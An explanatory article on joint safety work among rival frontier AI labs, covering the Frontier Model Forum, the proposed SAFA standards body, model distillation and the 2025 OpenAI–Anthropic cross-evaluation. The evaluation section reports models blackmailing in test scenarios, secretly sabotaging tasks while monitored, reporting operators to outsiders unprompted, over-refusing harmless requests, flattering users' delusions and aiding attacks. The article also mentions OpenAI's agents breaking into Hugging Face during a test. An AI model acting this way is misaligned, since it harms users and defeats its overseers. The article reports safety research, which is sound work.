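# Joint safety research bodies among rival frontier AI labs

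## What is a pre-competitive consortium, and why would rival labs form one?

A consortium is a body that several firms fund and govern together while they go on competing. Unlike in a merger, each firm keeps its own products, staff and owners. Many consortia limit themselves to pre-competitive research, meaning work whose results rivals agree to share because none expects to win customers by keeping them private. The standard example is SEMATECH, which American chip makers set up in 1987.

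In AI, the rivals are the frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest capability then available. Because that level keeps rising, the term needs a cut-off. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit, in July 2023. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months. A company can therefore trail the leader by most of a year and still count. The Forum chose this looser definition to include more companies that could contribute. Amazon and Meta have since joined, according to the Forum's *Membership*.

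Much of the research that these companies might share concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A misaligned coding system might delete the tests that a program fails instead of fixing the program, which would raise its score without improving the software. A safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties set levels of model capability to required safeguards. It might require, for instance, tighter security around any model that could give real help to someone building a biological weapon. Sixteen companies promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to write such frameworks, and 12 major developers had published one by the time the Frontier Model Forum began a series of reports on how to put them into practice. Each company still writes its own framework and sets its own thresholds, and a joint body could help them agree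 on common ones.

### Why labs spend too little on safety

Most industries do not need a consortium to make their products tolerably safe, because customers avoid dangerous products, injured people sue and regulators impose fines. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that all three pressures are weaker in AI. Buyers cannot inspect a neural network for hidden faults, and even developers have trouble measuring how risky a model is. The harm may fall on people who never bought the product, or may exceed what the company could pay in damages. Regulators need a detailed understanding of a technology that changes quickly. The point about regulators has lost some force since 2019, as Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, because the European Union's AI Act now requires providers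 of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their risks and report on them.

Competition makes the shortfall worse. If one company cuts its safety testing to release sooner, its rivals expect to fall behind and have a reason to cut theirs too. All of them can end up with riskier products and roughly the same places in the race. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety in this way. Askell and colleagues attribute the difference to regulation, liability and market forces, which already make drug companies bear more of the cost of their failures. They acknowledge that their argument depends on an advantage to being first. Companies that enter a market late often do better, because they can copy the leader and learn from its mistakes, and Askell and colleagues say they are analyzing the more pessimistic case.

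Even if labs weren't racing, they would produce too little safety knowledge, because the lab that produces it captures only part of its value. If one lab finds a reliable way to detect that a model is concealing its reasoning and publishes it, every other lab can use the method for free. The effects of an accident also spread beyond the lab responsible. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models and code, during a security test. The break-in added urgency to a joint standards plan involving OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the American technology outlet The Information. Google and Anthropic had no part in the accident.

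Suppose a study costs 10 and is worth 4 to each of four labs. No lab would pay for it alone, even though it is worth 16 to the four together. If they split the cost, each pays 2.5 and comes out 1.5 ahead. But once the results are public, a lab that stayed out also gets the full 4 without paying. This is free riding, which means benefiting from shared work while contributing little to it.

| Labs that pay | Share of each payer | Net gain of each payer | Net gain of each lab that does not pay |
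|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −6 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | (no such lab) |

When all four labs pay, any one of them does better by leaving, because its gain rises from 1.5 to 4. When only three pay, none of them does better by leaving, because the other two would each lose 1 by continuing, so they would drop the study and the lab that left would get nothing. Voluntary payment can therefore settle at three payers and one free rider, or at no payers if each lab expects the others to hold back.

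A consortium can change this with a contract that lets the study proceed only if all four labs pay. A lab that leaves then loses 1.5. The contract must be binding, because otherwise the fourth lab could refuse to pay and expect the other three to proceed, since they would still come out slightly ahead. Another remedy is to share the results only with members. This works well enough for manufacturing methods, but it partly defeats the purpose of safety research, because a lab without the method is more likely to have an accident that hurts everybody.

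In this example, the labs are equals and know in advance what a study is worth. Real labs differ in size and have to guess its value. If the study were worth 11 to one lab, that lab would pay for it alone, and its smaller rivals would wait for it to do so.

Money is also not the only cost. Staff and computing power that go into safety work do not go into the next product, and here what matters is whether a lab believes that its rivals will hold back as well. Askell and colleagues express this as a comparison of expected payoffs. Let p be the probability that the rival develops its systems carefully. Let a be a lab's payoff when both are careful, b its payoff when it is careful and the rival rushes, c its payoff when it rushes and the rival is careful, and d its payoff when both rush. Being careful is then rational when

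p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d.

For example, if a = 3, b = −2, c = 2 and d = 0, the condition reduces to p > 2/3, so a lab that is at least moderately confident in its rival will be careful. If winning becomes more lucrative and c rises to 4, the condition becomes p > 2, which is impossible, so the lab rushes however much it trusts its rival. A joint body can raise p by letting labs see one another's work, but it has much less influence on c, the prize for getting ahead.

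The authors acknowledge that this is a simplification. Labs deal with each other repeatedly, which helps cooperation because a lab that cheats can expect its rivals to retaliate later. But a lab may underinvest in safety without meaning to, and its rivals may be unable to tell whether it has kept its word.

### Five forms of cooperation

The forms of cooperation below are ordered by how much labs give up, from sharing facts to handing over control of research.

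1. Exchanging information. Labs tell one another about incidents, weaknesses in their models and methods that work. This exists: the Forum announced an information-sharing agreement among its members in March 2025, though Felstead found very few public details of how it operates.
2. Pooling grant money. Labs pay into a common fund that supports outside researchers. This exists too, in the Forum's AI Safety Fund, as Felstead described it in 2025.
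3. Testing one another's models. In a cross-evaluation, one lab runs safety tests on a rival's model with the rival's consent. OpenAI and Anthropic did this as a pilot in 2025, each using its own internal tests, and only on models that the other had already released.
4. Writing common standards. Labs agree on what to test, what to report and which results should hold up a release. Voluntary guidance exists, and best practices and support for standards form one of the three mandates of the Frontier Model Forum, but an industry body with the job of turning such guidance into rules for the labs is still a plan.
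5. Running a shared laboratory. Rivals put staff, money and computing power under one management, which does alignment research for all of them. Among frontier labs this is only a proposal, though the possible collaborations that Felstead lists include two of its ingredients, shared computing power and the joint building of models for safety tests.

OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body is provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA. Sources told The Information, for *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the three companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority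 for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that it is modelled on FINRA, the industry-run body that sets and enforces rules for American brokers. In late September the organisers were still discussing who might run SAFA, and there is no sign that it has opened since.

In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, joined several countries in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* lists commitments to follow common technical standards, permit some independent testing and give early warnings. Google and Meta had not signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

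Labs could do some of this by telephone, but one reason they use an intermediary is that agreements between rivals draw scrutiny under competition law. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that sharing work on alignment, misuse detection and similar tasks could save effort, since that work uses limited computing budgets. He adds that companies sharing it directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need a third party as an intermediary. Another reason is that safety work is hard to separate from the product. Askell and colleagues point out that research ideas, datasets and code are often entangled with a company's commercial plans. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more faithfully reduces risk but also makes the model easier to sell, so a lab may hesitate to call it pre-competitive.

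### Lower risk, or legitimacy cover?

Supporters of joint bodies hold that pooling safety work lowers the risk from AI even while the members compete. Askell and two colleagues, all then at OpenAI, gave an early and careful version of this view. They argued that joint research would produce solutions every lab could use, build the trust that the payoff comparison requires by letting labs see what the others were working on, and help them decide together what was too dangerous to publish. They suggested starting with widely useful work, such as common benchmarks, shared datasets for safety research, and methods for formally verifying what a system can do. Companies would agree not to compete by cutting safety but would still compete over everything else.

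The Forum's founders made a similar case in their joint launch announcement, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Forum* (2023), where they promised to advance technical evaluations and build a public library of solutions for the whole industry. Felstead goes further, arguing that coordination can reduce risk by more than separate improvements at each lab, partly because it gives every lab a stake in the others' standards.

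The opposing view is that a joint body gives its members legitimacy, by earning public trust or delaying regulation, without changing their conduct, while the race to build more capable models continues as before. In the 2019 paper, Askell and colleagues already note that industries sometimes use self-regulation to pre-empt government regulation, and that the results vary widely. They contrast the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects American nuclear plants and has a good reputation, with Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, which has a weaker one. They tentatively attribute the difference to the nuclear body's agreement with a government regulator that can impose real penalties.

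Critics made the charge more directly in 2026. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum doubted that such organisations solve the problem of governing AI, and thought that companies and policymakers sometimes create new institutions in response to outside worry. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law scholar at the University of Ottawa, did not object to the content of the Paris call but said that voluntary commitments fail when no regulator follows them up.

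Critics could also point out that the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) names Anthropic's head of global affairs and Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs among the members' representatives. This is weak evidence, since companies ordinarily send executives to govern a trade body and leave research to researchers.

SAFA's history does not fit the simplest version of the charge, that companies set up their own body to keep the government out. According to 李, the White House had drafted an order for a public-private regulator, but the effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia publicly objected. Officials then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went further. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer had also called on Washington to set formal safety standards and create a regulator,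 according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). A subtler version of the charge remains, that Congress may feel less need to act once SAFA exists, whatever SAFA's founders intended.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards and wants each company to answer for its own products, ETV Bharat reports. In his view, a joint body is unnecessary whether or not its members are sincere.

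Both accounts could also be partly true. A shared test might catch a dangerous flaw in every member's model but also reassure the members enough that they release new models faster, which economists call risk compensation. The strongest evidence that a consortium works would be a lab that delayed, changed or withheld a model, to its own disadvantage, because of something it learned through the consortium. The number of published reports is much less informative, because an effective consortium and one that exists for show would both publish them.

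## What has the Frontier Model Forum done?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined on 20 May 2024, according to the dated list in the Forum's *Publications*. Chris Meserole became its executive director in autumn 2023. By the end of July 2026 the Forum had published 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single topic) and five longer technical reports. It also helps fund outside research and runs a private channel through which its members warn one another of dangers.

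### Members, board and budget

To join, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. All six members are American. xAI, which makes the Grok models, is not a member, and neither is DeepSeek or any other Chinese developer. *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), submitted in writing to a House of Representatives subcommittee that June, lists the same six companies as in 2024.

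The absence of companies such as xAI and DeepSeek limits what the Forum can do about the AI race, because its meetings give members no confidence that those companies will hold back on risky work. Requiring members to have a safety record may make this worse, since it keeps out the companies whose practices most need to improve. But members would be reluctant to describe a dangerous capability to a company they did not trust with it, which is an argument for the requirement.

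A board with one representative from each of its six members oversees the Forum. Judging by the job titles in the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, the representatives of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI work in policy or public affairs. The other two are a director for AI and machine learning at Amazon Web Services and Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer. In 2024 the Forum promised on its website a global advisory board of leaders from across the field. By September 2026 it had removed that promise from the page, and it named only Meserole and the members' representatives in its summary of who runs the Forum.

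The budget is small.

| | FY2024 | FY2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating revenue | $2 million | $3 million |
| Share of spending on programmes | 55% | 61% |
| Share on administration | 42% | 35% |
| Share on development (usually fundraising) | 3% | 4% |

If the Forum spent all its revenue, its programmes received about $1.1 million in the first year and $1.8 million in the second. The 2025 revenue would come to $500,000 per member if split equally. A budget of this size can pay a few people to bring experts together and write up what they agree on, but it could hardly pay for independent testing of six companies' models.

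The Forum is a 501(c)(6), the American tax category for trade associations, but it has a policy against lobbying. Some people doubted from the start that its work could be kept separate from lobbying. Mark Fagan, a lecturer at Harvard's Kennedy School who wrote a book on lobbying, told Fortune (2023) on the day of the launch that any attempt to influence policymaking can count as lobbying. He expected lawmakers to view the Forum "cautiously, but also take advantage of it", because the technology was so new that they would need the industry's expertise.

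The Forum has since sent five formal comments to American government bodies and testified to Congress. In the testimony, Meserole said he would refrain from advocating specific policy measures. He then recommended that policymakers strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and asked for clearer guidance on antitrust and export control law. These requests are mild and may well be good, but they seem to be the same kind a trade association would make.

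### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund has let the Forum do more for outside researchers than its own budget would allow. The four founding companies set up the $12 million fund in late 2023 with Jaan Tallinn, an investor who co-founded Skype, and three philanthropic organizations, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard and McGovern foundations. The annual report does not list Amazon or Meta as supporters. It also does not divide the $12 million between companies and philanthropists, so it is unclear how much the labs gave.

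The first round of grants gave $4 million to 12 recipients, an average of about $330,000. They worked on biosafety evaluations, methods for dealing with dangerous capabilities, and ways to identify deceptive behaviour in models. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients, an average of about $470,000. It covered biosecurity, cybersecurity, synthetic content and the evaluation of AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. The Forum did not list deception, the first-round topic closest to alignment, among the second round's areas, though some of the work on agents may cover it.

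The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum took over, so the labs' own body now manages a fund that pays researchers to write tests for the labs' models. The reason for the handover was innocent enough, and the annual report contains no evidence that it has changed who gets money. Still, a researcher who hopes for a second grant now has more reason to avoid embarrassing a member. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

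The fund's best-known product is the Virology Capabilities Test. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built it to find out whether a model can give practical help with laboratory work on viruses. The test has 322 expert-checked questions and combines text with original photographs and microscope images. The questions deal with troubleshooting rather than textbook facts. For example, a question might describe an experiment, show a picture of the outcome and ask what went wrong.

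A beginner with a textbook can still fail without an experienced colleague to look at the dish and spot the mistake. A model that does well on the test could take over part of that colleague's role, whether for a student or for someone trying to make a weapon. Because the pictures are original, the answers are also less likely to be in a model's training data. SecureBio has made the questions available to safety teams, regulators and academic researchers, so rival labs can run the same test and compare scores.

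The test measures a model's knowledge, but making a weapon also requires materials, equipment and hands-on skill. A high score is therefore a reason to examine the model more closely, though it is far from proof that a novice could make a weapon with its help.

Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts for testing whether models assist with bacterial weapons. At the time of the annual report, Nemesys had not released them because it was waiting for a review of whether publication would be dangerous. Publication would let labs outside the Forum use the prompts, but it may also help people who want to make such weapons.

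### A common threshold for biological weapons

Most of the Forum's own publications concern misuse (harm that a model's users intend), mainly involving biological weapons and cyberattacks. Of the 18 issue briefs, only *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, from January 2026, has a title clearly related to alignment. The phrase refers to overseeing a model by reading the reasoning it writes before answering.

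A safety framework needs a point at which extra precautions begin, and *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a good example of the Frontier Model Forum's briefs, describes several ways a company could set it. The company could use the amount of computing power used in training, which is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger. It could use the estimated probability of a catastrophe, which is closest to what matters but very hard to estimate. Most members chose something in between, either a capability they can test for or a scenario in which the model helps somebody do harm.

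The Forum found that its members' thresholds were slight variations on one idea. A model crosses the threshold if it can significantly help people with limited scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use. The table below compares the members' versions in May 2025. For the several companies that had more than one tier, it shows the tier closest to the shared idea. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

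| Company | Whom the model would help | How much help counts | Compared with what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | "Material" help, enough to produce and deploy a CBRN weapon reliably | Other public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | "Significantly" assists them in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons | Online resources at the level of 2023 |
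| Google DeepMind | An actor with few resources | "Significantly" assists, with a substantial increase in the ability to cause mass casualties | Not stated |
| Meta | Small cells with low or moderate skills | Enough for them to succeed at complex chemical and biological work | Other research and tools now available |
| Microsoft | A low-skilled actor | "Significantly" lowers the barriers to a known CBRN threat | Not stated |
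| OpenAI | A novice with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |

The wording is close enough to call a consensus, but two labs could apply it to the same model and reach opposite conclusions. The Forum acknowledges that nobody has defined "significant", so each developer still uses its own judgment, which may make results hard to compare between companies.

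The last column may matter even more. Suppose novices succeed at 10% of a set of planning tasks using the web of 2023, at 30% using everything available today, and at 35% using a new model. The new model adds 25 percentage points to the 2023 baseline, which its developer would probably call significant. It adds only 5 points to today's baseline, so the developer might release it with no extra safeguards. A moving baseline also causes a problem when companies are racing each other. Once one company releases a dangerous model, everyone can use it, so the next company's equally dangerous model adds almost nothing to the baseline.

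The Forum calls this a shifting goalpost and sees it as a reason to use a fixed year. It adds that a fixed year may become too rigid as the world changes, and does not settle the question.

In the brief, the Forum recommends that members draw on several kinds of evidence, because no single test can settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. It suggests checking whether the model does much better than other resources at five things: generating ideas for a threat, acquiring materials, designing a weapon, releasing it, and carrying out biological research on its own. Crossing the threshold should inform a decision about further assessment or safeguards. The Forum does not ask members in the brief to delay a release, adopt a common baseline or publish their results.

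The Forum compiled this consensus from frameworks its members had already published, so it is hard to say how much of the agreement it caused. The discussions behind the consensus may have already brought the companies' wording closer together. The written consensus at least gives new developers something to copy and shows critics which words are vague.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member has published a framework that treats advanced cyberattacks as a key risk. Published frameworks can still be weak, however. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an independent assessment, scored 12 developers' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score was 18%. A framework that matched the best score any developer achieved on each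 criterion would have reached 54%.

The 12 developers assessed are not the same group as the Forum's six members, and AI companies may fairly object to being measured against nuclear power standards. But the gap between 18% and 54% compares developers with one another, so that objection doesn't apply to it. Each practice that would close the gap is already in use somewhere in the industry. Spreading such practices is the first of the Forum's three mandates, and by the time of the assessment the Forum had published four technical reports on implementing frameworks.

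### A scale for jailbreaks

In the second half of 2026, the Forum released a common scale for grading jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting a model past its safeguards. A company that receives dozens of reports has to decide which to fix first, and until now each developer has graded them in its own way. The AI Frontiers commentary *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* criticized developers for grading reports by opaque criteria and often giving outsiders no way to report a jailbreak at all.

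The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* presents version 1.0 of the framework, which covers only cyberattacks. An assessor gives a jailbreak four scores. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, each score runs from 0 to 3, and the ends of the scale are roughly as follows.

| Dimension | A score of 0 | A score of 3 |
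|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer | The model attacks about as well as it would with no safeguards |
| Capability scope | The technique works for one action or target only | It works, without redesign, for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | A skilled person has to steer the model throughout | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
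| Ease of discovery | Finding it takes great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure how serious a jailbreak is, and the other two dimensions measure how likely someone is to use it. The four scores add up to a rating from low to critical, but capability gain can also set a maximum or minimum for that rating. For example, a jailbreak that anyone can find online might get a model to flood a website with traffic until it goes down. It would score 3 for ease of discovery, but criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain is 0 and the rating stays low. The company should still deal with it under its ordinary policies. If the same jailbreak produced a much stronger attack than criminals can buy, the rating would rise.

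The baseline moves as models improve, so a jailbreak that rates highly in 2026 could score 0 for capability gain in 2028. A moving baseline is sensible for deciding what to patch first, but it would make the scores a misleading record of how dangerous models are becoming, for the reason the Forum gave in its 2025 biosafety brief.

The framework closely resembles a draft that Anthropic published in July 2026 when it made its Fable 5 model available again. Anthropic had worked on the draft with its partners in Glasswing, a programme that gives trusted security practitioners access to its models' cyber capabilities. Tom's Hardware noticed the likeness but could not confirm that Anthropic had shaped the Forum's version. If Anthropic did, the Forum would have deliberately organised a spillover, in which rivals benefit from one firm's research without paying for it.

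The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and it has invited comments until 21 December 2026. Until then, it advises against relying on the scale. Executives from five members praised the framework in the announcement. There was no statement from Meta, which may or may not mean that it disagrees. The announcement doesn't set a deadline for fixing jailbreaks rated critical or require members to tell other companies about them, so members could give a jailbreak the same rating and respond differently.

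### What members tell one another in private

Members do have a way to warn each other, which is the agreement on information sharing that the Forum announced on 28 March 2025. It is voluntary, and according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* it covers three categories:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws that compromise a model's safety or security, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
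- Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. A member might pass on details of a suspected attacker or of the method used.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, or a model's capacity to act autonomously.

In February 2026 the Forum published its first progress report, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. It said members had shared information of all these kinds, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, which had supported their efforts to make their models safer. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a researcher or an attacker. The Forum had protocols to keep the exchanges confidential, protect intellectual property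 and comply with antitrust law.

Outsiders can verify almost none of this. They don't know how many jailbreaks the collection holds. The update also omits which companies contributed most, how quickly warnings spread, and whether any lab changed a safeguard or held back a model because of a warning. Felstead's 2025 complaint about the lack of public detail still largely applies.

Some of the secrecy is justified because a public list of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings each year, the typical time before a member acted on one, and how many warnings led to a changed safeguard, without revealing any technique. Those figures would also show whether some members read everyone else's warnings but send few of their own, which is easy to do under a voluntary agreement.

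None of the three categories is for accidents. If a lab's agents break into another company during a test, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the closest fit is probably capabilities of concern. In its February update, the Forum said it expected separate channels for reporting incidents to emerge and promised to work on making them compatible with its own. On 12 May 2026 it published an issue brief on the subject, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*. A warning helps fellow members protect their own systems, while a public authority that receives a report can investigate the lab where the accident happened.

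The founders also wanted the Forum to pass information to governments, but this has moved more slowly. The 2025 agreement is among the member companies, and in February 2026 secure channels that include governments were still a goal. Meserole pointed out in June that many developers have their own voluntary arrangements with the American government, including with its Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

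Even so, he told the subcommittee that policymakers had known relatively little about how AI hacking skills were developing. He mainly argued that the latest models should not have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers had predicted that the best score on a well-known software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026, and the leading models reached around 80%. Anthropic's Mythos then scored 93%, only slightly above the projected path. If the trend was that easy to see, the labs and the Forum had not done enough to show it to lawmakers.

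The Forum also plans to try sharing information with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs. That could let some rival labs take part without first becoming members.

### Model copying

The clearest public example of members acting together concerns distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. A "student" model learns to imitate a more capable "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions, which costs far less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but they object when outsiders do it without permission.

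The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation*, published on 23 February 2026, describes several ways to copy a model by training another on its answers. An outsider might ask the model to solve hard scientific problems and write out its reasoning, then use thousands of these solutions as training data. They might also submit flawed reasoning and train on the corrections, or ask the model to grade other answers and explain its criteria. Another method trains a separate program to tell the copy's answers from the original's, then trains the copy until the program can no longer tell them apart. All of these methods also have innocent uses, which makes copying hard to detect. Developers often hide a model's full reasoning from users, which makes copying harder but also makes it harder for outside researchers to check how the model reached an answer.

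The safety argument is that the student model gains the teacher's abilities but not its safeguards. A copied model may write excellent code, including code for attacks, but have learned little or nothing about when to refuse. Meserole added in his testimony that the danger grows if the copier releases the model openly, because nobody can then stop its users from misusing it. He also warned that foreign rivals could use copying to develop AI faster, and that state-linked hackers could then use that AI against the United States.

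The labs also have a commercial reason to cooperate. Bloomberg's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about attempts to copy their models in breach of their terms of service. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, but Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. One source said American officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs Silicon Valley's labs billions of dollars in profit a year. In a memo to Congress, OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs' work.

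The safety argument can be sound even if the labs also have commercial motives. A copied model without safeguards is dangerous no matter who loses money, and companies that pool information could make copying harder than any one of them could alone. If OpenAI closes a suspicious group of accounts, the people behind them can move to Google, which will recognise them sooner if OpenAI has described them.

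But the case is weak evidence of how far the labs will cooperate when safety requires a large sacrifice. In the earlier example, each lab gained from a shared study but gained more if the others paid for it. Here a lab has less reason to leave the work to others, because helping its rivals block a copier also weakens a competitor of its own. It also gives up little by sharing information about a third party's behaviour rather than its own mistakes. Reporting a dangerous flaw in its own model is much harder for a lab, since rivals could use the news against it.

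The Forum's definitions of distillation also reflect developers' interest in controlling their models more than an interest in safety. The Forum counts distillation as authorised when a company copies its own model or has a permissive licence to copy an open one. Adversarial distillation, in its terms, often involves covert access and a breach of the developer's terms of use. But permission doesn't determine whether the resulting model has adequate safeguards, which is what matters for safety. Someone could copy an open model with its developer's full permission and strip out every refusal. A company could also copy a closed model against its developer's terms and add stronger safeguards than the original's. Only the second copy would break the rules that the three labs are reportedly working together to enforce, though the first would be more dangerous.

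## What happened when rival labs tested each other's models?

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, and on 27 August each published its findings. This went further than warning fellow Forum members about attackers or copiers, because each company let a competitor look for faults in its products and describe them publicly. OpenAI (2025) called it the first major exercise of its kind between labs.

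### How the exercise worked

Anthropic tested OpenAI's general-purpose models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Customers could already use all six models.

Each company tested the other's models through an API, the interface that outside programmers use to send requests to a model. Each also relaxed some of the safety filters that sit outside its own models, because they would have interfered with tests of how the models themselves tend to behave. With those filters fully in place, some of the harmful answers that the testers saw might never reach a user of ChatGPT or the Claude app.

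Each lab chose its own tests and graded the results, with no outside referee. According to Anthropic's account, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025), the two companies exchanged findings before publication to avoid major misunderstandings. This also gave each company a chance to object to embarrassing findings, and outsiders cannot tell whether either did.

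### Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models

Anthropic did most of its testing with an automated tester, a version of Claude Opus 4 without the usual refusals. Starting from 250 prompts, it played the part of users and invented situations for the models. Another copy of Claude then scored about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and 250 of 80 turns, without knowing which model it was judging unless the conversation revealed it. Anthropic's staff also reviewed some of the conversations and ran the same tests on Claude for comparison.

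| Behaviour | OpenAI's models | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Helping a user do serious harm | Frequent in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, much rarer in o3 | Opus 4 resisted more than the two GPT models, and Sonnet 4 was about as cautious as o3 |
| Refusing harmless requests in extreme scenarios | o3 in about 4% of conversations | Sonnet 4 in under 1% |
| Encouraging a user's delusions | All models at times, especially GPT-4.1 | All models at times, especially Opus 4 |
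| Reporting its operator to outsiders without permission | Occasional | Occasional, slightly more often in Opus 4 |
| Secretly sabotaging a task while another model watches | Less successful | More successful, mostly because the test setup suited Claude |

In the misuse tests, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed advice on planning terrorist attacks, making drugs and writing spyware, usually without much persuasion. Anthropic's instructions had encouraged the models to cooperate. When Anthropic retested the models with a different automated tester, which had no list of scenarios to follow, the OpenAI models still did somewhat worse on misuse, but o3 did no better than Claude.

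Sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, was a problem to some degree in every model except o3. In the worrying cases, a model would usually question a user's delusion and suggest getting help at first, then begin to encourage the user after a few more messages. Even o3 went along with a simulated cancer patient who believed their oncologist was poisoning them, and gave advice on collecting evidence.

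Anthropic also used fictional scenarios in which a model could choose to do something harmful. o3 resorted to blackmail in 9% of runs and o4-mini in 1%. Anthropic had to modify the scenarios for these two models, so their figures are not comparable with those for the others. It had also built the scenarios around Claude's known weaknesses, which may make them worse at finding weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Bowman and colleagues treat the results as proof that all the models will sometimes behave this way, and advise against using them to rank models.

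The setup put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage in other ways. Most of the tests used a plain-text format for tools that Anthropic had developed for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations. Anthropic doubts that this changed its findings on misuse or sycophancy, but it made the findings on deception and self-preservation harder to interpret, and Anthropic published no scores from the automated tester for those. A Claude model also graded the answers, and it might prefer answers that resemble its own. Even so, Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were, overall, at least as well aligned as its own models, which suggests that the exercise was not just an advertisement.

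### OpenAI's tests of Claude

OpenAI tested whether Claude kept to its instructions, resisted jailbreaks, made up facts, and deceived people under pressure.

A model gets instructions from the company that deploys it and requests from the user, and it should follow the company's instructions when the two conflict. In one test, users tried to extract a password that the model had been told to keep secret. Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored a perfect 1.000. In longer conversations where users pressed the model to break its instructions, Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3. But OpenAI's testers had written those conversations to exploit weaknesses in OpenAI's own models, so the conversations may not have exposed Claude's.

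Claude resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In one test, though, it performed about as well as o3 after OpenAI accounted for its automatic grader's mistakes.

In the tests for hallucination, or stating made-up facts, Claude declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions. It made few false statements, but it also gave far fewer correct answers than o3. OpenAI had turned off web browsing to make the tests harder, and with browsing the models all do extremely well on questions like these.

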